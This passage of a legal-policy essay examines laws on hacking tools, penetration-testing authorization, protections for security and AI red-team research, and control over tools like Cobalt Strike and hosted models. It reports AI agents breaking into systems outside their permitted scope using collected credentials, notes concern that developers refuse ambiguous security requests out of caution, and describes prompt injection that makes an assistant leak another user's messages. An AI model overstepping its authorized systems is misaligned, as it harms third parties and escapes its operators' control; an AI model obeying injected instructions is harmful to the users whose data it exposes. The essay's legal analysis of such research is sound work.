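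The first, 18 U.S.C. 2512, makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to manufacture, sell, possess or advertise a device whose design "renders it primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. The prosecutor must prove that the seller knew, or had reason to know, what the design made the device useful for, but not that he wanted anyone to eavesdrop. The statute also bans advertising any other device as a tool for secret interception, so a seller can break the law by promoting an ordinary recorder as a way to bug a colleague's phone.

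Software is not obviously a "device" under section 2512. In August 2017 the FBI arrested Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who had become famous that May for stopping the WannaCry malware, over an older program called Kronos. Prosecutors said he had helped to write Kronos and a partner had sold it. In 2018 they added charges over a second program, UPAS Kit. Some of the charges were under section 2512. Hutchins argued that the statute defines a device as a "device or apparatus", and that a program is neither in ordinary English.

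Nancy Joseph, a magistrate judge in Wisconsin, recommended in October 2018 that the charges go ahead. emptywheel's *When Insisting on the Letter of the Law Counts Amounts to Being* (2018), a blog post critical of the prosecution, quotes her as finding "simply no authority" for the argument that software can't be a device. She thought excluding software would be a "hyper-technical" reading of a broad statute and left the details to a jury. emptywheel objects that the government had already conceded that the computer, not the malware, would do any intercepting. The objection has some merit, because if the victim's computer is the only device, a person who sells the program has not sold a device.

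District Judge J. P. Stadtmueller accepted the recommendation in February 2019, noting that most courts that had considered the question were open to treating software as a device. Hutchins pleaded guilty that spring to two of the ten counts, including one under section 2512, and the judge sentenced him to time served. No jury or appeals court considered that question in his case.

Prosecutors also charged Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, a program that secretly recorded the screen of a phone or computer so that the customer could watch from elsewhere. As in the RAT prosecutions, the marketing was better evidence than the code, because parents can lawfully use such software on a young child's phone. Investigators found that Fleming had promoted it for spying on spouses and partners and had helped customers do so. He pleaded guilty in federal court in San Diego in January 2026.

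Section 2512 has little to do with most break-ins by agents. Courts generally limit interception to capturing a message as it is being sent, so copying a customer list from a server does not count. An agent that planted a program to copy a company's emails as they arrived would come much closer to interception.

### The United States: circumvention tools

The second statute is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which protects the digital locks on copyrighted works. Section 1201(a)(2) bans trafficking in any technology, product, service or component that meets one of three tests:

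- its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work;
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention;
- the supplier markets it for circumvention, or knowingly works with someone who does.

The ban covers a tool that meets any one of the tests. A copyright owner can sue without proving that the supplier meant to help anyone infringe, while a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The act applies to hacking tools because software is a copyrighted work and its access controls can be digital locks. But the lock must control access to a copyrighted work, and many break-ins, such as one using a stolen password, may not involve circumvention.

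| Rule | What the item must be | What the supplier must intend or know |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest article 6, EU article 7, UN article 11 | Designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intends its use in such a crime |
| UK section 3A(1) | Any article | Intends its use in such a crime |
| UK section 3A(2) | Any article | Believes such use is likely |
| German section 202c | A program its author visibly intended for computer crime | At least expects and accepts such a crime |
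| US section 2512 | Primarily useful, by design, for secret interception | Knows or has reason to know this |
| DMCA section 1201(a)(2) | Meets the design, use or marketing test | No intent to infringe needed in a civil suit |

### An ability that nobody designed

A general-purpose model may learn to hack without anyone planning it. Training a model to find and repair bugs will probably also make it better at exploiting them. The programmer of an older exploit framework wrote each attack deliberately, but a model's developer may discover what the model can do only by testing it after training.

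Under the treaties and the German decision, a model is not a prohibited tool just because it turns out to be able to hack. "Designed for the purpose" requires that someone intended the purpose, so a tool that is merely suitable for it does not qualify. Even deliberately training a model to hack would not be enough, because the prohibited purpose is crime rather than hacking itself. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of exploits so that hospitals can find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

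Knowledge acquired later doesn't change this. A developer that finds its new office assistant can break into banks, and releases it anyway, may well be negligent, but it still hasn't designed the assistant for that purpose. Britain's "believes likely" offence is the most likely to apply because it has no design test, but the developer would have to believe that misuse was likely, not just possible. The developer might also argue that a hosted model stays on its servers, so it hasn't supplied customers with an "article". The treaties avoid that argument by covering anyone who makes a program available online.

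The US statutes depend less on the developer's plans. Section 2512 depends on what a product's design makes it useful for, and the DMCA's second test depends on the product's commercial uses, so an unplanned ability could count under either. A general model is safe under both because interception and circumvention are a small part of what people do with it. A reseller who advertised the same model for breaking digital locks would fail the DMCA's marketing test.

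A developer shouldn't be able to avoid these offences just because a model learned an ability in training instead of being programmed with it. If the developer tried 20 versions of a model and kept the one that was best at hiding from antivirus software, a court could reasonably find that the developer had designed the model to hide. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the purpose was criminal.

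### Exploit-trained models, attack packages and published weights

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Someone who fine-tunes a model on exploits has "adapted" it in the ordinary sense, so the treaty and German tests depend on what he adapted it for. If he sells the model to security teams for testing their own networks, it is probably lawful. If he removes the model's refusals and advertises it to criminals, it is probably a prohibited tool. In either case, the company that trained the original model has not adapted it for crime. In Britain the customers matter more than the training data, and if the seller checks who they are, that would be good evidence that he did not believe misuse was likely. Section 2512 would apply only if the model's main use were secret interception. The DMCA is a greater risk for a model trained specifically to defeat software locks,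 because such a model may have few other commercial uses, though the act exempts some security research.

A package of prompts and tools that turns a general model into an attack agent, such as ARTEX, falls more easily within these laws because it has a single function. ARTEX's creator presented it as a testing tool, so under the treaties and the German decision a prosecutor would need evidence that he intended it for criminals. In Britain, a creator who later learned that most of his users were criminals and kept offering the package might commit the second offence, even if he disapproved of them. Section 2512 would again apply only if the package mainly intercepted messages, and the DMCA only if it mainly defeated access controls, but an ordinary attack agent does many other things as well.

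The definitions also differ in ways that matter for AI. The German offence covers only computer programs, passwords and other security codes. The code that runs an agent's commands is certainly a program, but a page of instructions in plain German probably is not, and a criminal court may not stretch the word to include it. Model weights are long lists of numbers that do nothing until other software runs them, so a defendant could argue that they are not a program either. The British offence avoids this gap because it covers "data". The DMCA covers any technology or component. Under section 2512, a prosecutor would need a court to go further than the *Hutchins* rulings and treat weights as a device.

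Publishing the weights of a general model does not make them a tool designed for crime under the treaties or German law, and they have too many other uses to be banned under the first two DMCA tests. The British "likely" test is more troublesome because publishing supplies the weights to everybody at once. If the "article" is the file the developer uploads, somebody will almost certainly misuse it, but if each downloaded copy is a separate article, any one copy is unlikely to be misused. Both sides could draw on the guidance, since the developer posts the weights openly without vetting recipients, but many people use them lawfully.

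Treating model weights as speech might not protect their publisher in the United States. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against a magazine that had posted it. The court reasoned that the DMCA regulated what the program could do, not what it expressed. Because that program did far less than a general model can, the precedent is more useful against weights trained specifically to defeat digital locks.

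The furniture shop owner in case one is easier to charge than any of these suppliers. If he obtained the agent's software to attack his rival, he would commit the third British offence before the agent scanned anything. However, a subscription to a hosted agent may not count as obtaining an article. The exploit the agent writes for the rival's server is a clearer example of a prohibited tool than the model that wrote it, and he intends to use it. The purchasing manager in case two and the engineers in case three have no such intent. An exploit written for a simulated network is also made for authorized testing, even if the agent later uses it elsewhere.

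### Early intervention or a deterrent to defenders?

The best argument for tool offences is that they let the authorities act before there is a victim, which matters especially when an agent can break in within hours. An offence of supplying the tool also lets police investigate through test purchases, as the FBI did with Kronos. An expert at a 2007 Bundestag hearing similarly said that the authorities could fight phishing effectively only if nearly every stage of an attack was punishable.

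A tool offence may also help victims when an attack fails, because it doesn't depend on the intruder getting in. *Strafanzeige von Daniel Freund und der GFF* (Freund, 2025), a criminal complaint by a German member of the European Parliament and a civil rights group, cites section 202c over an attempt to put spyware on his devices. The complaint does not show that prosecutors will bring a charge, and the complainants did not know who was responsible.

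Critics answer that the ban mainly affects honest people. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026), a paper for Germany's computer science society, argues that criminals get the tools anyway while researchers lose them. It proposes that Germany amend or abolish section 202c and punish the criminal use of a tool instead. Its claim that researchers cannot learn to use such tools without breaking the law goes too far, because the professor's classes were lawful under the constitutional court's reading. But researchers may still fear an investigation or a search, which could leave them without their computers for months even if a court later ruled in their favour.

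Prosecutors in the Hutchins case cited an article he had written about a flaw in a rival piece of malware, and claimed that he had broken into its control panels to hurt a competitor. emptywheel saw this as a threat to anyone who publishes ways to defeat malware. In Britain, the CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argued that guidance was no substitute for changing the law. Prosecutors who follow guidance may decide not to bring charges, but the conduct remains illegal.

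There is little evidence on how often prosecutors charge these offences. Lewys Martin, one of the sentencing examples in the Crown Prosecution Service guidance, pleaded guilty under section 3A, but also to offences connected with attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police. Fleming's conviction was the first of a US consumer spyware seller in more than a decade. Tool offences may be rare in court partly because prosecutors can bring other charges with heavier penalties. The British guidance notes that supplying an article for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison, five times the maximum under section 3A. Even if prosecutions are rare, the offences could still do harm, because the figures don't count researchers who abandon projects for fear of being charged.

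## Permission to test, and legal protection for security research

The treaties on hacking tools exempt authorized testing, and the CFAA punishes only unauthorized access. Authorization means permission to enter a computer, or part of one, from someone with the power to give it. A penetration tester gets that permission before starting. Many people who find security flaws never ask for it, because they came across the flaw by chance or expect the owner to refuse. They must rely on other legal protections, most of which are weaker.

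### Open and closed gates

The CFAA doesn't define unauthorized access, and for years courts disagreed about whether breaking an employer's rules or a website's terms of service was enough. The Supreme Court settled part of the question in *Van Buren*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His login was valid, but his department let officers use the database only for police work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held 6–3 that a person who is allowed to obtain information does not violate the act by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose.

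The Court's test is whether a gate is up or down. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, explains that this makes the CFAA a trespass law, whose basic wrong is getting past a closed gate. An outsider who breaks into a company's network commits that wrong, and so does an employee who gets from her own files into a payroll database closed to her. Van Buren did not, because his login gave him access to the database he searched.

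The Court didn't decide what kind of restriction makes access unauthorized. One footnote points towards authentication, such as a password check, but another leaves open whether a contract or policy could be enough. Kerr, a law professor, prefers authentication and wants courts to separate real barriers from "speed bumps". The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that the effect of a cease-and-desist letter is still uncertain. The Ninth Circuit avoided that question in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Project DISCO suggests that contractual limits might bind insiders, who have agreed to them, while outsiders would be liable only for crossing a technological barrier.

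This uncertainty matters less for break-ins. A server with an unpatched flaw still has a closed gate. Paige Thompson scanned the internet for misconfigured servers, collected the credentials they exposed and copied data, including details of about 100 million Capital One credit card applicants. She argued that her scanner had merely found credentials that were available. The law firm Nixon Peabody reports that the trial judge, Robert Lasnik, compared this to claiming that someone who finds a key instead of smashing a window must have permission to enter. He let the charges go ahead in 2022.

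By the same reasoning, the agent in case two was not authorized to log in to the supplier's system. Thieves had posted the salesman's password online, but they could not give anyone permission to use it. The purchasing manager's defence is still that she didn't intend the agent to log in.

### What a testing contract has to settle

When a hospital hires a firm to attack its network, the contract should list the addresses and applications the testers may attack and exclude anything too dangerous to touch, such as the machines that control drug pumps. It should also set the dates and hours of the test, the methods the testers may use, and the conditions under which they must stop, for example if a clinical system slows down or they find traces of a real intruder. The testers also need the phone number of someone they can reach at any hour.

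A tester who attacks a server that isn't on the agreed list has entered a computer without permission. If he attacks a listed server an hour after the test was due to end, he has broken the contract, but less clearly committed a crime, because the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren* whether a limit that exists only in a written document can make access unauthorized.

The contract gives testers little protection if the person who signs it has no authority over the system. The hospital can permit an attack on its own computers. But if it rents its appointment system from a software company, the servers belong to that company or to a cloud provider, and the testers may need their permission too. Security firms have not always checked this carefully. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity in 2020 that his company would typically have accepted a list of addresses from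 a client's chief security officer as enough.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The hospital might promise to pay if the software company sues the testers over an attack the hospital had no right to approve. The testers might promise to pay for damage they cause by ignoring the limits. An indemnity only shifts losses between the parties to the contract, so the software company can still sue and a prosecutor can still bring charges.

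### The arrests in Dallas County

In 2019 Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire to test the security of its buildings and computers. Two of the firm's testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, went to the Dallas County courthouse after midnight on September 11. They found a door unlocked, closed it, and opened it again by slipping a plastic cutting board through the crack. When the alarm went off, they waited for the police.

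They showed the deputies a letter that described the job and listed state employees who could confirm it. The deputies called some of them and seemed satisfied. Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had the two men arrested. The contract prohibited forcing doors open and tampering with alarms. Leonard believed the men had done both, though Coalfire denied that they had touched the alarm. One person named in the letter didn't answer the phone, and another said he didn't think the men had permission for a physical break-in.

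The parties also disagreed about after-hours entry. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (De Mercurio and Wynn, 2026), the testers say the court administration had specifically asked them to enter covertly after hours. Court officials said they hadn't expected this. A law firm that investigated for the courts found the contract ambiguous on this point (Associated Press, 2019).

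The investigators found a more serious problem, which was that the state may not have had the power to give permission. The county provided security for the building. The state courts seemed to have authority over the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but it was unclear whether that authority extended to the rest of the courthouse. If it didn't, the state had hired two men to break through a door it had no right to let them open, and better wording about methods or hours would not have solved that.

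DeMercurio and Wynn spent almost 24 hours in jail on burglary charges, which prosecutors reduced to trespass and then dropped in January 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff, and their lawyer reports in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to pay $600,000. The testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized, but they dropped the suit in return for the payment, so no court ruled on that. They couldn't recover from the court administration that had sent them, because state law made it immune.

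The case concerned a building and state burglary law, so it isn't a precedent under the CFAA. But a similar dispute could easily arise over a computer system, where one organisation often owns the data, another runs the software and a third owns the machine.

### Research without prior permission

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy is in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of the department's manual for prosecutors. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn mainly to improve the security of that class of device or service, or of its users.

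The policy also protects some people who aren't researchers. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. They can't charge someone with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking a public website's terms, or because a contract said that permission would end automatically. The tester who ran an hour late is therefore fairly safe from a federal charge. But if an owner revokes permission in a clear letter that the defendant receives and understands, the department treats any later access as unauthorized.

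A defendant can't escape a charge just by describing what he did as research. The Department of Justice gave the example of someone who looks for flaws to extort the owners. Thompson's lawyers likened her to an ethical hacker, but she had also used other people's servers to mine cryptocurrency, and a jury convicted her a month after the department published its policy.

The Justice Department's CFAA policy guides federal prosecutors but gives researchers no right that a court can enforce, so a defendant couldn't have a charge dismissed on the ground that the prosecutor ignored it. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) adds that the policy doesn't affect private lawsuits or state hacking laws, some of which are broader than the CFAA.

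The department took its definition of good faith from the Copyright Office, which had recommended it for an exemption to the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks. The exemption lets a researcher get past a lock on software for good-faith security research if she lawfully acquired the device she is working on or has permission from the computer's owner or operator. Unlike the charging policy, the exemption is law, so it binds prosecutors and copyright owners. But it applies only to the DMCA and is expressly no defence under the CFAA. It must be renewed every three years, and was most recently renewed in 2024. It doesn't allow anyone to sell tools for breaking the locks.

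### Promises from system owners

Many companies publish disclosure policies, which tell outsiders how to test their systems and report flaws. Some also pay for reports through a bug bounty. A policy may include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. GitHub promises not to sue anyone or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. IBM (2025) uses nearly the same definition of good faith as the Justice Department and adds its own requirements.

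HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a standard text from a company that runs bug bounties for other companies, goes further by declaring good-faith research authorized. A promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it, but the owner's permission removes something a prosecutor has to prove. HackerOne also says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection afterwards. But a company can authorize access only to systems it controls, as the Coalfire case showed.

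### Research defences in Europe

Belgium has had a statutory defence for security researchers since February 2023, now part of its 2024 cybersecurity law. A researcher commits no hacking offence if he has no intent to defraud or harm, does only what is needed to confirm the flaw, and doesn't publish it without the national cybersecurity authority's consent. He must send a short report to the authority and the system's owner within 24 hours of discovering the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. The law also gives him some protection from liability for passing on the information, but not for damaging the system unnecessarily.

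Portugal adopted a similar defence in December 2025. It covers unlawful access and interception by a researcher who wants only to find and disclose flaws, seeks no gain beyond normal pay, and reports immediately to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. The law excludes some methods, including phishing, password theft and malware. It also requires the researcher to delete any data within ten days of the flaw being fixed. The defence prevents punishment but doesn't stop the owner from suing for damage.

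In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a bill under which accessing a system to find a flaw would not have been unauthorized if the access was necessary and the researcher intended to report the flaw. The governing coalition collapsed the same week, and parliament never voted on the bill. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research, but in 2026 Germany's computer scientists were still pressing for a change. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and share flaws. Until such protections become law, researchers in both countries have to get the owner's permission or rely on prosecutors not to charge them.

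| Protection | Does it bind prosecutors? | Does it bind private plaintiffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing contract | In effect, for systems the client may open to testers | Only the client |
| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors, but no court will enforce it | No |
| DMCA exemption | Yes, on breaking digital locks | Yes, on breaking digital locks |
| Company safe harbor | Only where it gives permission | Only the company that adopts it |
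| Belgian defence | Yes | Partly, for making the report |
| Portuguese defence | Yes | No |

### When an agent leaves the permitted systems

All these protections assume that a person decides which computer to enter next. When an agent decides, the researcher may learn only afterwards that the test has reached a stranger's computer.

Suppose the hospital's testers use an agent that finds a password for the billing contractor's system and logs in. Neither the testing contract nor a safe harbor published by the hospital would permit this. The testers still have the defence that they didn't intend the entry, as long as they stop the agent when they notice. The contractor isn't bound by the hospital's promises and can sue for negligence.

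Whether the testers count as good-faith researchers under the Justice Department's policy should depend on how they set up the run. They have a decent argument if they configured the network to block every address outside the list, watched the agent, and shut it down at the first stray login. If they only put the list in the agent's instructions and left it unattended, it is much harder to argue that they designed the test to avoid harm, because the incidents of 2026 showed that agents don't reliably stay within the limits their instructions set.

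Case three fits the definition badly. The developer was doing security research in the ordinary sense, but nobody planned to use what the agent found on the software firm's server to make such servers safer, and letting the agent run unwatched with an open internet connection was not a way to avoid harm. The engineers' lack of intent is a better argument that they didn't commit the crime than that they qualify for the research policy.

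Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section and helped develop the department's approach to good-faith research, also doubts that such a case is a crime. Of intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, he said, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today" (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that after several such incidents an AI company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do. Knowing what agents might do falls short of the policy's requirement that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the particular access unauthorized, but it does weaken a company's claim that its next test was designed to avoid harm.

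The European defences wouldn't help much either. The developer in case three could hardly claim that copying the firm's files was necessary to confirm a flaw, and it might not discover the break-in in time to report it. Portugal's ban on password theft would be a particular problem for agents, because many of the intrusions in 2026 involved credentials that the agents had collected during their tasks.

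Researchers who use agents also need a model that will do the work. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, examined ten state bills on advanced AI, four of them now law. The bills don't regulate researchers, but they also don't protect authorized research done with a model. Several require large developers to plan for cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, which could also describe an authorized scanner running overnight. Ordinary tests are far outside the bills' scope, because they cover only disasters, generally those with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io worries that developers will refuse ambiguous requests out of caution, though it admits that this is an inference and that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills.

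It recommends Connecticut's law as a model because that law defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, so a test done with permission is not one. Even under that law, a developer can refuse the tester's request.

### Is it hacking to trick a chatbot?

Research on AI models raises a different question, because the researcher usually has an ordinary account and attacks the model by typing. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that prompt injection, which uses text to make a model ignore its restrictions, can violate the CFAA. Kilovaty treats the restrictions as a gate made of code, so a user who deliberately gets past them enters without authorization. Kilovaty also counts the forbidden answer as information obtained from a computer, even if the model has only just generated it.

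Kilovaty compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a website form to make the database reveal or change its contents. It is well established that SQL injection can be a crime, but the analogy works for only some prompt injections. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, examines different types of attack, and the law may well treat them differently.

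If a researcher persuades a chatbot to explain how to hotwire a car, she has sent text from her own account and received text in reply. Under *Van Buren*, the question is whether she entered files, folders or databases that were off limits to her, and it is hard to say which those would be. The chatbot's refusal looks more like one of Kerr's speed bumps than a real barrier to access, and Kilovaty acknowledges this difficulty. The case would be different if she hid instructions in an email so that a company's AI assistant, on reading it, sent her another person's messages. She would then have taken stored information from a part of the system that was closed to her, much as in an SQL injection.

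Kilovaty would reserve criminal law for limited cases, such as obtaining malicious code. But the CFAA has no test for how dangerous information is. An (a)(2) offence can become a felony if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000, and dollar value is a poor measure of the harm malware could do. Most researchers who test chatbots are fairly unlikely to face a federal charge, since the Justice Department won't prosecute someone only for violating public terms of service.

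### Safe harbors for testing AI models

Researchers are more likely to lose their accounts. AI companies' terms often prohibit trying to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that the implicit threat of a ban discourages people from showing that a system is unsafe. A researcher can't continue the work without access, and might also hesitate to offend a company she would like to work for.

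In 2024, Shayne Longpre and a large group of co-authors proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise researchers legal and technical protection, as he describes in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. The legal protection would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows disclosure rules. The technical protection would keep such researchers from losing their accounts, for instance by letting independent institutions vet them or by offering a fair appeal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

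The group's follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrows more practices from software security. It calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with safe harbors, and a centre to pass reports to every affected company, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on several models.

Supporters of this research also asked the Copyright Office for a DMCA exemption to let them test generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs. HackerOne (2024) welcomed the Justice Department's support for extending research protections to AI. Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming* describes a letter in which Senator Mark Warner backed the exemption. The Office refused it in October 2024. It accepted that the research was valuable but concluded that the main obstacles came from the companies' control of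 their own platforms, not from the ban on breaking digital locks. That seems right, because the exemption wouldn't have restored a banned researcher's account.

As HackerOne (2025) pointed out, the Justice Department's policy also doesn't explicitly cover tests for harms other than security flaws, such as toxic output. Someone who shows that a hiring tool rejects older applicants, for example, has found a serious fault but not necessarily a security vulnerability.

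In January 2026 HackerOne published a separate safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to sue (HackerOne, 2026). They also agree to relax some restrictive terms of service and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorized research. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. An airline that builds a booking assistant on another company's model can authorize tests of the assistant, but the model's developer could still close the researcher's account.

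The largest developers have kept more control over who tests their models. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, reports that OpenAI selects outside testers for its own network and decides which projects they work on, though researchers can also apply to a separate access programme. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing done only to find a reportable vulnerability. The researcher may do only what is needed to prove the flaw exists, must not copy or delete data, and must coordinate with the company before publishing. These rules are reasonable for testing a website but less suited to research that requires thousands of attempts to make a model misbehave.

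### Protection for careless testing

A safe harbor could also protect people who test carelessly. Almost any AI developer can describe its experiments as safety research, and most would be telling the truth. In case three, a rule that blocked all legal claims over good-faith research would leave a small software firm paying for a test it never agreed to. It would also give the developer less reason to spend money on isolating its next test.

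Supporters reply that good faith depends on a researcher's methods as well as motives. The Justice Department and HackerOne both require researchers to design their work to avoid harm, and Belgium limits them to what is necessary and requires a report within a day. Longpre and his co-authors would protect only researchers who follow disclosure rules, and would require outside vetting for those who want protected accounts.

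Most of these conditions were written for people, who can stop and think before opening another file. With an agent, the researcher has to take most of the precautions before the run begins. It would therefore be sensible to protect agent research only if the network blocks access to everything outside the permitted systems and someone who can stop the run is watching it. The developer in case three would not have met either requirement.

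It would also help to treat protection from prosecution separately from protection from paying for damage. A researcher who hit the wrong server despite taking proper care doesn't deserve a criminal record, but the server's owner still has to pay for the cleanup.

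## Control over a tool after release: Metasploit, Cobalt Strike and hosted models

Penetration testers need attacks that work, and anyone who supplies such attacks widely will eventually supply a criminal. The supplier's ability to respond to misuse depends largely on how it distributes the tool. The makers of Metasploit publish their code for anyone to copy, while Fortra, the company behind Cobalt Strike, sells licences to buyers it has checked. A developer that hosts its model gives out no copies. A supplier that can do more about misuse after release also gives a victim's lawyer more failures to allege.

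### Metasploit: free to copy

The security researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit in 2003, and the security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009. The core framework is open source, so people can download it, change it and pass it on without giving their names. Rapid7 can delete an exploit from the official version, but not from the copies people already have, and those copies work without contacting the company. If Rapid7 stopped maintaining the framework, the tool would slowly become less useful as software makers patched the flaws it exploits, though volunteers could keep adding new exploits.

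Rapid7 has more control over the editions it licenses itself. According to Rapid7's *Notice of U.S. Export Controls for Restricted Products*, government customers outside the United States and Canada need an export licence to obtain Metasploit Pro or Metasploit Community Edition. The notice doesn't mention the open-source framework, and restricting the other editions does little to stop a criminal who can get the framework for free.

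Open publication also helps defenders. When a flaw becomes public, an administrator can run the Metasploit exploit against her own server to check whether her patch worked, without a vendor vetting her first. But a criminal can also get Metasploit anonymously, so if the police find it on his laptop, Rapid7 may have no customer record to show them and no account to close.

### Cobalt Strike: vetted buyers and cracked copies

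Testers use Cobalt Strike once they are inside a network, to see how far an intruder could get before anyone noticed. It installs a small program, Beacon, which receives commands from the tester's server. In its compliance statement, the vendor, Fortra, admits that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates". The company therefore screens every order and trial request, considers whether the buyer has a plausible use for the product, and reports all export sales to the US government. It makes the trial version worse at evading defences. It also puts a customer identifier in the files that the licensed version generates, which could help investigators trace a misused copy to its buyer.

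MDSec, which sells a similar tool called Nighthawk, doesn't let prospective customers run a trial copy on their own machines, because such trials are one of the most likely ways for a tool to leak. It also finds that a high price and a minimum number of licences put off most buyers who aren't established security teams.

But vetting can't stop people who never buy a licence. Criminals stole older versions of Cobalt Strike and altered ("cracked") them. Britain's National Crime Agency says unlicensed copies have been criminals' go-to intrusion tool since the mid-2010s. The legal product came with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill to use the copies.

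In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about security threats, went to court to stop criminals from using cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware spread with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Microsoft also reports that, over two years, hackers used such copies in attempts to infect roughly 1.5 million devices. On March 31, a federal court in New York allowed the three organisations to disrupt the criminals' infrastructure. The organisations did not know who the criminals were, but the order let them notify internet providers and emergency response teams, who helped take the servers offline. The action included copyright claims because the criminals had altered Fortra's and Microsoft's code.

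Police forces then made their own attempt. In the last week of June 2024, they and their private partners targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries and took down 593 of them. The investigation had begun in 2021 and involved more than 40 coordination meetings (Europol, 2024).

Fortra's *Update stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike*, published shortly before the second anniversary of the court action, reports that the number of unauthorized copies observed in use fell 80% over two years. The partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. They had also cut the average time between detection and takedown to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. These are the company's own figures, and they count only the copies that somebody found. They also don't show that attacks became rarer, because a criminal who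 loses Cobalt Strike can switch to another tool. Still, a fall of that size suggests that a supplier can substantially reduce the use of stolen copies if it works at it for years with help from courts and police.

Fortra has less power over copies that are already running. In December 2026, after what it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event", the company took its download server offline and revoked every current licence key. Harrison (2026), in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance*, explains that a new version will reject the old licences, but existing installations will keep working until their licences expire. This avoids interrupting testers in the middle of a job, but it also means Fortra can't immediately switch off an installation that someone is misusing.

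### Hosted models: control over each customer

A developer that hosts its model can act much faster. It can change the model's behaviour for everyone overnight, or refuse one customer's request while answering another's. Developers commonly use separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check requests and answers for signs of misuse, and they can suspend an account when they find a pattern of attacks. But they can't take back an exploit that the model has already written.

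In 2026 the leading developers began to offer different levels of hacking ability to different customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme for verified defenders that the company launched in February. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April the company added tiers that unlock more powerful abilities for users who pass stricter checks. Users in the top tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Within weeks, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of that model's successor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber.

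Anthropic was more restrictive at first, giving Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. By June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), more than 200 companies and governments had access, and others had spent two months lobbying for it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, named after its programme for these partners, Anthropic admitted that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had them either.

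Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public soon afterwards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* describes how the model passes some questions about cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the new safeguards and, according to SecurityWeek, found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats them for all kinds of requests. That is encouraging, but an attacker may need only one answer, which doesn't require a universal jailbreak.

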